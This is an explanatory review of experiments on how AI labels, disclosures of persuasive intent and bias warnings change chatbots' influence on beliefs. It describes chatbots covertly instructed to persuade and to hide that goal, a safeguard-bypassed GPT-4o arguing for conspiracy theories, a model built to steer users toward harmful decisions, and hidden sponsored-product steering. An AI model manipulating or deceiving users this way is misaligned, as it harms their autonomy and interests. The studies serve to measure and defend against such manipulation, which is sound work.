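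The treatment led to a large improvement, with people in the five treatment arms ending 13.64 points below those on the waiting list. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the main barrier to AI support in this kind of therapy may be what people expect of it, not how well it works.

### Why the trial doesn't show that the label has no effect

The confidence interval is too wide to support that conclusion. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided that a difference of 3.32 points between AI and human feedback would be large enough to matter, and the interval for the label's effect extends beyond 3.32 points in both directions. It is compatible with an AI label reducing the treatment's advantage over the waiting list by about 30% or increasing it by about 40%.

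The trial stopped early, after recruiting 263 of a planned 480 people, which left about 44 in each arm. Only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the main questionnaire at the end. The analysis also used weekly scores, which helps, but it assumes that those scores account for any difference between people who dropped out and people who stayed. The AI label doesn't seem to have driven people away, since 46 of the 87 people with an AI label answered the final question about who wrote the feedback, as did 46 of the 89 with a human label.

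The interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. A trial with that standard error has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least nearly 7 points, or half the benefit of the whole treatment. A line about who wrote the feedback is unlikely to have that large an effect.

Many participants also doubted the label. On the scale from 0 to 100, people with the human label averaged 46.5 and people with the AI label averaged 26.5, so the label moved belief by only 20 points. People who received AI feedback under a human label leaned towards thinking that an AI had written it. The consent form may have added to participants' doubt by warning them that the researchers might mislead them. The question also came only at the end, when people who had improved might have been more inclined to credit a human.

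If the effect on symptoms is proportional to the change in belief, a label that everyone fully believed would have five times the effect, with five times the uncertainty. The interval would run from about 28 points better to 20 points worse, so we could conclude almost nothing from it. The calculation is crude, because a rating of 50 doesn't mean that a person's response is halfway between their responses to an AI and to a human therapist. But it shows how much a weak manipulation adds to the uncertainty from a small sample.

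People who received feedback did no better than people who worked through the modules alone. Their final scores were 0.96 points higher, with an interval from 4.69 points lower to 6.60 higher. If the feedback had little effect, there was little for patients' beliefs about its author to change. The comparison is weak, however, because only 20 of the 44 people assigned to the modules alone completed the final questionnaire.

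The researchers did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, as recruitment was ending, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what they had planned. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI within the past three years. Neither fact is evidence of a particular error, and the paper acknowledges most of the weaknesses described here.

### The case that expectations still matter

Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients with the same disorder all took escitalopram, an antidepressant. Some were told the truth, and others were told that it was an "active placebo", a pill that causes side effects without treating the illness. The second group's response rate was less than a third of the first group's.

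The escitalopram patients, however, heard that their pill would not treat their anxiety. An AI-identity label only tells patients whether a human or an AI wrote some of the comments on their exercises, so they could still expect the rest of the treatment to work. If the effect depends on how much benefit people expect, the description of the pill should have a much larger effect than the label.

*Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on patients' expectations of treatment. In one analysis of 81 groups with 12,722 psychotherapy patients, those who expected more benefit tended to do better, though the correlation was small (0.18). In another, expectations predicted outcomes about as well in digital treatments as in face-to-face ones.

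Such correlations don't prove that optimism helps, since patients with milder problems may expect to improve because they are more likely to. But even if the whole correlation were causal, the Swedish trial could not have detected the effect on symptoms. The gap in credibility between human and AI feedback was about half a standard deviation. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives about 0.09 standard deviations of symptoms, or 1 point on the anxiety questionnaire. That would hardly matter to one patient, though it could add up in a service that treats very large numbers of people.

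Expectations could matter more before treatment starts. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite ten studies with 1,588 people in which expected benefit was the strongest predictor of whether someone accepted a digital treatment. The Swedish trial couldn't measure this effect because everyone in it had volunteered after seeing recruitment material that mentioned AI.

The review recommends ways to raise expectations, such as explaining the evidence for a treatment, writing warmly and showing videos of former patients. In one experiment, a therapist who seemed both warm and competent changed patients' expectations more than one who seemed only warm or only competent. But Schaeuffele and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested most of their specific suggestions in digital treatment, and they warn that unrealistic promises can backfire.

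Blease explains how AI could make patients worse through a nocebo effect. A patient who spots a mistake in a chatbot's advice, or fears one, may become more anxious. In a 2024 survey, 56% of American adults doubted the accuracy of health information from chatbots. Blease also suggests that AI could help prevent nocebo effects by presenting facts in a less frightening way, such as telling patients that 80% of people have no side effects rather than that 20% do. Both ideas are plausible, but the Swedish trial provides little evidence for or against them, because a psychologist had checked the AI's messages and the label barely convinced people.

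### What a decisive trial would need

A better trial would need many more patients. With the same design and dropout rate, it would need roughly 750 people in the feedback arms to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3.32 points, and about 8,000 to detect a 1-point difference. Keeping more patients until the end would reduce both numbers. A better trial would also use a form of support already known to work better than self-help, so that beliefs about it have something to affect.

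Researchers would need to ask patients what they believe and how much benefit they expect soon after the first feedback arrives, not only in the final week. The analysis should keep all patients in their original arm, including those who doubt the label, and count dropout as a separate outcome.

Patients who have agreed to be deceived have a reason to doubt whatever they are told. A study could avoid deception by giving everyone AI feedback that a psychologist has reviewed, and varying only whether a truthful introduction emphasises the AI or the psychologist. This would test a narrower question than whether a human or an AI wrote the feedback, but it is close to the choice a clinic faces when it describes such a service.

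A trial of this kind could also test whether it matters if people believe the AI cares about them or wants to manipulate them. Rubin and colleagues and the Swedish researchers varied only who had supposedly written the words. The MIT experiment did vary motive, but it didn't measure symptoms. Researchers could add an arm that describes the AI as caring and compare it with a plain AI label. Telling people in treatment for anxiety that their therapist was trying to manipulate them would be much harder to justify.

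## Telling users that a chatbot is an AI, or that it was instructed to persuade them

In the experiments on emotional support, people took less comfort from a message when they thought an AI had written it. An argument about drug imports depends much less on what its author can feel, and telling people that an AI wrote such an argument usually makes no detectable difference to how much it persuades them. Telling them that a chatbot was instructed to change their opinion can matter much more. In a British experiment in 2026, telling people this roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, although an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories found no reduction.

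### Labels on written arguments

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues recruited 1,725 Americans in July 2024 and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their agreement with one of four claims, read a message of about 100 words arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. One claim was that colleges should pay their athletes salaries. The others concerned drug imports, large-scale interventions in the climate, and social media companies' liability for harmful posts. Few people hold firm views on these subjects, so the messages had a good chance of persuading participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, each with statistics and an expert quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

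Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Agreement rose by 9.74 points out of 100 overall: 9.44 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

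The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for policy, because a labelling law would replace unlabelled text with labelled text. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 higher. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the message's effect. The comparison with the human label is less certain, because its interval extends to the AI label being almost 3 points worse.

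The label changed what many participants believed about the author, but opinions moved just as far with the label as they did without it. Among participants who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

However, the AI label also described the AI as an expert. Readers may have trusted the message less because a machine wrote it and more because the machine was described as an expert, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these reactions. They also found one exception to the general result, which was that older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points.

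When the researchers removed 86 people who had not believed the stated author, the AI label's disadvantage relative to the human label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, and the interval only just included zero. A message may be slightly more persuasive when people really believe a human wrote it. But two-thirds of the people removed had seen the human label, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade, as with the exclusions by Ballot and colleagues.

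An AI label can also make people doubt a text without changing their support for the policy it describes. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The participants were drawn from a random sample of postal addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most of these experiments. Half saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general.

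The result on support is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after everyone had read some version of the article. If the article didn't change anyone's support, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

The researchers told half of the participants beforehand what generative AI can do. They expected this to increase the label's negative effect on accuracy, but it reduced the effect. About half of the people they asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the effect.

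Labels also seem to make little difference to how much misleading text influences readers. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading article swayed readers' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

Labels affect images differently from text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that a photograph is evidence that something happened, and an image loses that value once people learn it isn't a photograph, whereas the truth of a written claim, such as a statistic about college sports, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

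### A debunking chatbot introduced as an AI or a person

Several experiments have tested how a chatbot's stated identity affects its influence in live conversation, mostly using chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. The method comes from a study of 2,190 Americans described in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). Participants explained a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their specific reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

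One suggested explanation for an AI's persuasiveness is that it seems impartial, or that people don't lose face by giving way to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. They introduced the same model, GPT-4o, as either an AI or an "expert", and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. About half the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference.

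The researchers also compared a statistical model that included the introduction and the style with one that left them out, and the data favoured the simpler model by about 518,000 to 1. Because the simpler model dropped six terms at once, this is only moderate evidence against each term, about nine to one if the odds are spread evenly.

The word "expert" only implied a human. In their comments at the end, 45% of the people who were told they were talking to an expert clearly described a person, and 21% suspected an AI. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%). Boissin and colleagues found that the result held when they left out the people who suspected an AI, and when they assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind at all.

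Two other experiments did find that how the chatbot was introduced mattered. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT. Some knew this, while others thought they were talking to an expert or a fellow survey respondent. ChatGPT reduced people's certainty more when it was introduced as an expert than as a fellow respondent. When people knew it was ChatGPT, it reduced their certainty no more than it did as a fellow respondent. This suggests that people responded more to the chatbot's perceived expertise than to the belief that it was human.

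But the experiment by Ballot and colleagues on COVID-19 conspiracy theories doesn't fit that explanation. Their "human" was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, none of them an expert on viruses, and the human label still worked nearly twice as well as the AI label. Part of that gap may exist because they removed people who doubted the human label. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their results differ from those of Boissin and colleagues, though neither experiment tested them. Health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and people may have grown warier of chatbots by the time of the later study.

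Tone is another possible explanation. To make the human label believable, Ballot and colleagues had a second model rewrite the chatbot's messages in both arms, which made them less polite. They doubted that this mattered, because Boissin and colleagues had found no difference between human-like and neutral styles. In an interview published by To Vima, however, David Rand, a co-author of the debunking studies, described unpublished experiments with a condescending chatbot. It was somewhat less effective than a neutral one when people knew it was an AI, but not when they thought it was an expert. Perhaps people forgive rudeness more easily in a person than in a machine. If so, an AI label could reduce a blunt chatbot's influence without affecting a polite one's.

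### One campaign chatbot and three notices

Users can know they are talking to an AI without knowing what its deployer wants from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label identifying the chatbot as an AI and a disclosure of its intent in the same experiment, with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

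Each participant gave their opinion of one of 60 policies, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and gave their opinion again. The researchers chose policies from a 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues on which chatbots had moved British opinion a good deal. They also reused that experiment's most effective system prompt, since instructions can make a model much more persuasive. In the prompt, they told the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to "persuade the user to support the following issue stance" by presenting new facts, research and expert opinion. They also told it, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them."

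People in the control arm saw an ordinary chat window. People in the AI-label arm first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which said that their partner was a chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least 10 seconds, and banners above and below the conversation repeated this throughout.

People in the intent-disclosure arm saw the same card with more information. In a highlighted box, they read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position it would argue for. They also read that the chatbot had instructions not to reveal this during the conversation. Below that, the card showed the first part of the system prompt word for word and listed the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. The banners in this arm repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion.

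In all three arms, the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They kept information about which notice a person had seen off the chatbot's server, so the chatbot could only respond to what people typed.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support (0 to 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
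| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived by the chatbot (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

### Why the AI label made so little difference

The chatbot seems to have been slightly more persuasive with the AI label than without it, but people in the AI-label group also started with slightly lower support. After adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the label changed the chatbot's persuasive effect by 0.06 points.

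The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the label changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction. The standard error was 1.23 points, so the estimate lay about three standard errors from each limit. If the label's true effect were as large as 3.7 points, an estimate this close to zero would turn up only about twice in 1,000 experiments. The researchers could therefore conclude that the true effect was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction.

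The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, is more informative than the test result. The 3.7-point margin was generous, since a drop of 3.7 points from 12.6 would cut the chatbot's influence by nearly 30%. The interval is consistent with a loss of at most about a sixth.

People probably learned very little from the label. Almost everyone in the control arm knew without it that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing an AI label. In the AI-label arm, 97.8% of people recalled the label correctly, so few had overlooked it.

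The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The label changed many people's beliefs about the author but made no difference to their opinions. Most readers apparently see little reason to reject evidence just because an AI assembled it, at least on policies they had not thought much about.

### What the intent disclosure changed

After adjustment, the intent disclosure cut the rise in support by 6.77 points compared with no notice, with a 95% interval from 4.36 to 9.19. It therefore probably removed between a third and three-quarters of the chatbot's persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also estimated the reduction separately for each of the 60 policies and found a reduction for all of them. That consistency is partly a product of their method, which pulls every estimate towards the overall average because only about 25 people discussed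 each policy.

About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not correctly recall it at the end. If it had no effect on them, its effect on the others would be about 8.6 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the disclosure could have made people read the chatbot's messages more warily even if they later forgot it.

Participants' other answers fit the idea that people start to argue back when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Those who saw the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws and arguing in their heads more than those who saw only the AI label (by 0.49 on a seven-point scale). They also found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62) and felt about 5 points out of 100 colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people in the control arm, so ending the conversation early does not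 explain the chatbot's loss of influence.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured people's final opinions before asking them about arguing back, so these answers can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift. The conversations are better evidence on timing because they took place before people gave their final opinions. The share of people who wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" was about twice as high with the intent disclosure.

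Some people may have changed their views as much as everyone else but not wanted to admit it after reading that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The open disagreement suggests that at least some of the resistance was real. But most people in every arm wrote no such disagreement, so this evidence can't establish how much of the resistance was.

Even people who saw no disclosure were surprisingly aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them. When asked whether they had noticed this, people in the control arm averaged about 4.6 out of 7, compared with about 5.2 among people who had seen the intent disclosure. That gap is modest given that the disclosure halved the persuasive effect. People in the control arm may have worked out the chatbot's purpose only after accepting its first few arguments, whereas the disclosure put people on guard from the start. It may also be that reading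 that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them affects people differently from merely suspecting it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

People who saw the intent disclosure were resisting a mostly accurate case, so the disclosure did not work by protecting them from falsehoods. The researchers used AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and check them on the web, and 95.7% passed. More than half of the claims that failed scored exactly at the cutoff.

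Whether that is good depends on what the chatbot left out, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A campaigner can mislead people with true facts that all support the same side. Someone who knows that a chatbot was told to argue for one side has good reason to assume it is leaving out the other side's best arguments, and to be less persuaded. But the data don't show whether 6.3 points was closer to the right amount than 12.6, because no group of participants heard both sides.

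### A debunking experiment in which disclosure did no harm

In *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), people were also told that an AI was meant to change their minds, and it made little difference. The study had 1,297 people discuss conspiracy theories with GPT-4 in eight versions of a debunking conversation. One version told participants outright about the AI's aim, and belief in the theories still fell. It also fell when people were asked to debate the AI, when its answers were kept short, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief did not fall when the AI had to persuade people without presenting evidence against their theory. According to Walsh, in *MIT study*, a version that gave evidence without friendly small talk worked.

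Rand told Nieman Lab that the debunking "still worked just as well" when participants knew what the AI was trying to do. He concluded that "telling people the AI isn't neutral doesn't undermine the effect".

But the experiment was less precise than the British one. It had 1,297 participants in eight arms, or about 160 per arm if the researchers divided them evenly, compared with about 500 per arm in the British study. If people's answers varied about as much as they did there, a comparison between two arms would have a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. If disclosure had halved a large debunking effect, the difference should have been visible, but a reduction of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed. So the two experiments probably disagree, though perhaps by less than it seems.

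### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The debunking participants may have had less to learn from being told the AI's intent. They had just written down a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, and the AI replied with evidence against it, so its aim was easy to see after one message. A campaign chatbot that opens with interesting statistics about housing is easier to mistake for a neutral source. If so, disclosing intent works only to the extent that it tells people something new, as is true of AI labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored posts that suggests the same. But their own control group had partly guessed the chatbot's purpose, so the two studies differ only in how obvious the intent was, and no experiment has measured that difference.

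The wording also differed. The British participants read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to keep its goal secret. This revealed an attempt to deceive as well as persuade, and people may react more negatively to deception. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Participants who saw the intent disclosure felt more deceived than the others, but their average rating was only 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers could easily test the explanation by leaving the sentence about secrecy, and the matching line of the prompt, off the card for half of the participants.

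Orchinik and Rand describe their warnings about political chatbots as light-touch, yet the warnings cut persuasion by about as much as the long British notice did. This gives reason to doubt that the wording explains everything, and the subject of the conversation may matter. Whether the moon landings happened is a question of fact, which good evidence can settle whatever the motives of the person presenting it. Whether to adopt a flat tax also depends on what people value and which consequences they hear about, so an advocate has more room to choose facts that suit one side. People could therefore reasonably discount an advocate more on tax than on the moon landings.

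The topic of conversation can't fully explain the results either, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a warning of political bias weakened a chatbot's effect on people's misconceptions. But warning people that a chatbot is biased is different from telling them it was instructed to persuade them. Nobody seems to have tested the same disclosure of persuasive intent on both people discussing a policy and people discussing a conspiracy theory.

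Accuracy alone does not seem to explain why debunking still works after disclosure. In the British experiment, the campaign chatbot's claims were also nearly all accurate, yet disclosure halved its influence. Truth also does not seem to be what makes these conversations persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed and instructed it to argue either for or against the theory. The model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it.

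That result makes it more important to test whether people who know a chatbot was instructed to convince them of a conspiracy theory resist it better than they resist a debunker, which the existing studies haven't done. A disclosure that made false arguments less persuasive without affecting true ones would be close to ideal, but these studies don't show whether any disclosure does this.

The studies' settings also differed. The debunking participants were taking part in research on conspiracy theories, while the British participants were talking to a chatbot that supposedly worked for a campaign, and people may trust a campaign's motives less. The debunking study is also about two years older and used an older model. If people have become warier of AI since then, as Ballot and colleagues suspect, the same notice might have a larger effect today.

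### Intent disclosures outside an experiment

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to conceal them all together, so they can't say which part reduced the chatbot's influence. They tested one model with one unusually effective prompt, on policies where people were known to be persuadable. The reduction was similar for the more and less persuadable halves of the policies, which is some reassurance, but the effect might differ for a chatbot that relied on flattery or personal stories.

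They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. Their participants saw one disclosure only once and had to look at it for 10 seconds. Someone who sees the same banner above every customer-service chat may soon stop reading it. The researchers did not ask about people's opinions again later, so the experiment also does not show whether the protection lasts after even a single conversation.

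The experiment may understate the effect of a disclosure in one respect. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, and only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a card left the study before the chat began. A voter who gets an unexpected message from a campaign can close it, and a notice that the chatbot was instructed to change their mind gives them a good reason to.

Campaigns have little incentive to disclose voluntarily that their chatbots were instructed to persuade. Compared with participants who saw only the AI label, those who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to see the organisation behind it suffer for using them. The differences were about a third of a point on seven-point scales. A campaign that admits its aim therefore loses half of its chatbot's influence and some of its reputation, while a rival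 that says nothing keeps both. A health department that disclosed it was using a chatbot to argue for vaccination would face the same losses.

A deployer could also write a false disclosure. In the experiment, the notice was accurate because the researchers copied it from the prompt they were using. A campaign could describe its chatbot as a guide to the issues while instructing it to win votes, and users could not check. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. An audit would require someone outside the campaign to see the system prompt.

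## Warning users that a model is biased, manipulative or wrong

The notice in the British experiment was accurate, but many warnings about AI are vaguer or less clearly true. These warnings can still make a chatbot less persuasive, even when it is right, so a drop in persuasion doesn't by itself show that a warning helped anyone.

### One model accused of opposite biases

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked what happens when politicians attack AI as partisan. President Trump has often called it "woke", and prominent Democrats have said that it repeats human prejudices. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for a US citizen, or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.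 Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms:

- The control arm saw only a waiting screen.
- The general-note arm read that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that its answers are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on contested issues.
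- The light-warning arm read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, so its answers might too.
- The strong-warning arm read much the same, plus some facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that it leaned right and that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The facts about Altman were true, but the two accounts of the training data contradicted each other, even though everyone talked to the same model. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive.

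Belief in the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control arm, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the light warning by 23%, so the material about Altman seems to have added little. The published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also reports that 34.4% of people in the control arm who had held the misconception strongly gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

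The warnings reduced persuasion among supporters of both parties. The reduction was larger among Democrats, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The research that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite on political slant mostly finds that models lean left, so the warning shown to Democrats had less evidence behind it, yet it worked at least as well as the one shown to Republicans. The warning screens did not mention that the model had in fact been instructed to choose its arguments, tone and style "to maximize persuasiveness".

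### Warned people argued more

A warning could make people stop listening, type a few words and wait for the conversation to end. To check for this, DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how much people wrote. They also had an AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge in which one the person argued more. Together, these judgements rank the conversations by how much the person argued. In the published version, each of 2,010 conversations appeared in about 60 comparisons.

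People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. A similar ranking showed no sign that they were more dismissive, although the AI model judged dismissiveness less reliably. The British experiment had much the same result when people knew that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

People can argue back out of good judgement or to protect a belief they already hold. DiGiuseppe and Robison think people were protecting their beliefs, because the warnings turned a conversation about economics into a contest between parties and people looked for reasons to resist the other side.

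The strong warning also lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally by 0.10 standard deviations, and their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions by 0.20. These are small changes after one short message. But someone who stops testing their opinions on a chatbot loses the chance to have it correct their mistakes, even as they avoid being manipulated by it.

How much the warnings harmed people depends on whether the economists are right. Some of the six pairs of statements concern matters of fact, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, while others are closer to opinion. In one pair, the statement counted as correct was that deficits are "a tool to manage the economy, not necessarily a problem", but a person could know the relevant economics and still worry about government debt. On the more factual questions, the warnings probably left people less well informed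 than they would have been without them.

### Why some warnings fail

The general note made no detectable difference. It reduced the fall in belief by an estimated 0.03 points and, allowing for uncertainty, weakened the chatbot's effect by at most about a sixth. Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, found that a general warning cut persuasion by about 46% without revealing what the chatbot would argue for. In their second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take had no significant additional effect, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

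The wording may explain why one general message worked and the other didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison's note mentioned "diverse datasets" and companies' efforts to reduce bias, so it was partly reassuring. Orchinik and Rand warned that a model may emphasise one side of an issue, which gives readers something specific to look for. The topics also differed, since Orchinik and Rand mostly asked about political opinions rather than economic claims.

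Warning people that an AI model is biased may not stop it from shifting their views. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and participants' own views moved towards that side. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

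One possible reason is that a writing assistant doesn't seem to be arguing with anyone. People can argue back when a chatbot makes a case for a policy, but when they accept an assistant's suggested ending to their own sentence, the argument becomes partly theirs. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. If they saw no attempt at persuasion, they would not have known what to resist, even when warned.

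People can also overlook commercial persuasion, even when warned about it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that steered people towards sponsored products. About 18% of participants detected the steering when they got no warning, and 9.5% did when the model was instructed to hide its intent. With an explicit warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels, about 35% detected it.

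### Notices that point to manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) attached much more specific warnings to a model that really was manipulative. They instructed Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to steer people towards a harmful goal while appearing to give ordinary advice. For instance, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. The 488 participants each chose a topic, sent the chatbot seven to ten messages, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

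About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a small tag. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Participants could also open a summary of the conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

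| | No notices | DISARM notices |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's goal (0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trusted that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Found the chatbot ethical (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Found the advice biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Planned to act on at least some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The notices reduced the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by 78%. The confidence interval for the reduction is 7.9 to 16.3 points, so the notices removed at least half of the effect and possibly all of it. People's plans to act on the advice changed less than their opinion of the chatbot did. Smith and colleagues point out that someone can recognise an adviser as manipulative and still follow the advice.

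The notices may have worked partly because people could check them against the text. In the MIT experiment, most people rejected the introduction that called the chatbot manipulative, and little in the conversation would have supported that description. DISARM, by contrast, highlighted actual phrases. One of 12 people interviewed about an early version had sensed that the chatbot was pushing but "didn't know how" until the tags appeared. Because the chatbot in that version was often so obviously manipulative that the notices added little, the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

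Timing may matter as well. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. People who had seen no notices then became less willing to act on its advice, but their average rating fell only to 3.63. The average for people who had seen notices was already lower than that before the explanation, and it then fell further, to 2.81. Learning about the manipulation afterwards did not fully make up for not being told during the conversation. But the notices contained more detail than the final explanation, so timing may not be the only reason.

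### What the DISARM experiment leaves open

Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. People with notices became less convinced that assistants give useful, competent advice (from 5.22 to 4.84 out of 7) and that they are honest about what they are trying to do (from 4.83 to 4.26). Without notices, the ratings fell from 5.26 to 5.04 and from 5.03 to 4.52. Of the four such ratings, only the belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell reliably further with notices. It dropped from 4.61 to 4.18 with notices but hardly changed without them.

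The researchers took the second set of ratings after telling everyone about the manipulation, so these figures don't show how the notices alone affected general trust. They do suggest that people generalise from one bad chatbot to others. People in both groups became less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, which may be healthy if they had relied on assistants too much before. But the researchers built this chatbot to manipulate participants, so it is weak evidence about the assistants they use at home.

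Many people went along with the chatbot despite the notices. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the notice group and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. People disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. These figures seem to include messages that people sent before the first notice, so they understate how much people resisted once they had seen it. People who resisted less also shifted further towards the chatbot's goal, but that may be because those who already agreed had less reason to object.

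DISARM also had an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface used that plan to decide what to flag. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. An outside company therefore couldn't yet add reliable notices of this kind to someone else's chatbot.

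Unreliable notices could do harm, because false alarms would lead people to distrust good advice and missing notices might make manipulative replies look safe. Smith and colleagues worry that even accurate notices could become a "protective honeypot", encouraging people to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot because they feel protected. Their experiment required people to send at least seven messages, so it can't show whether notices would have led them to leave.

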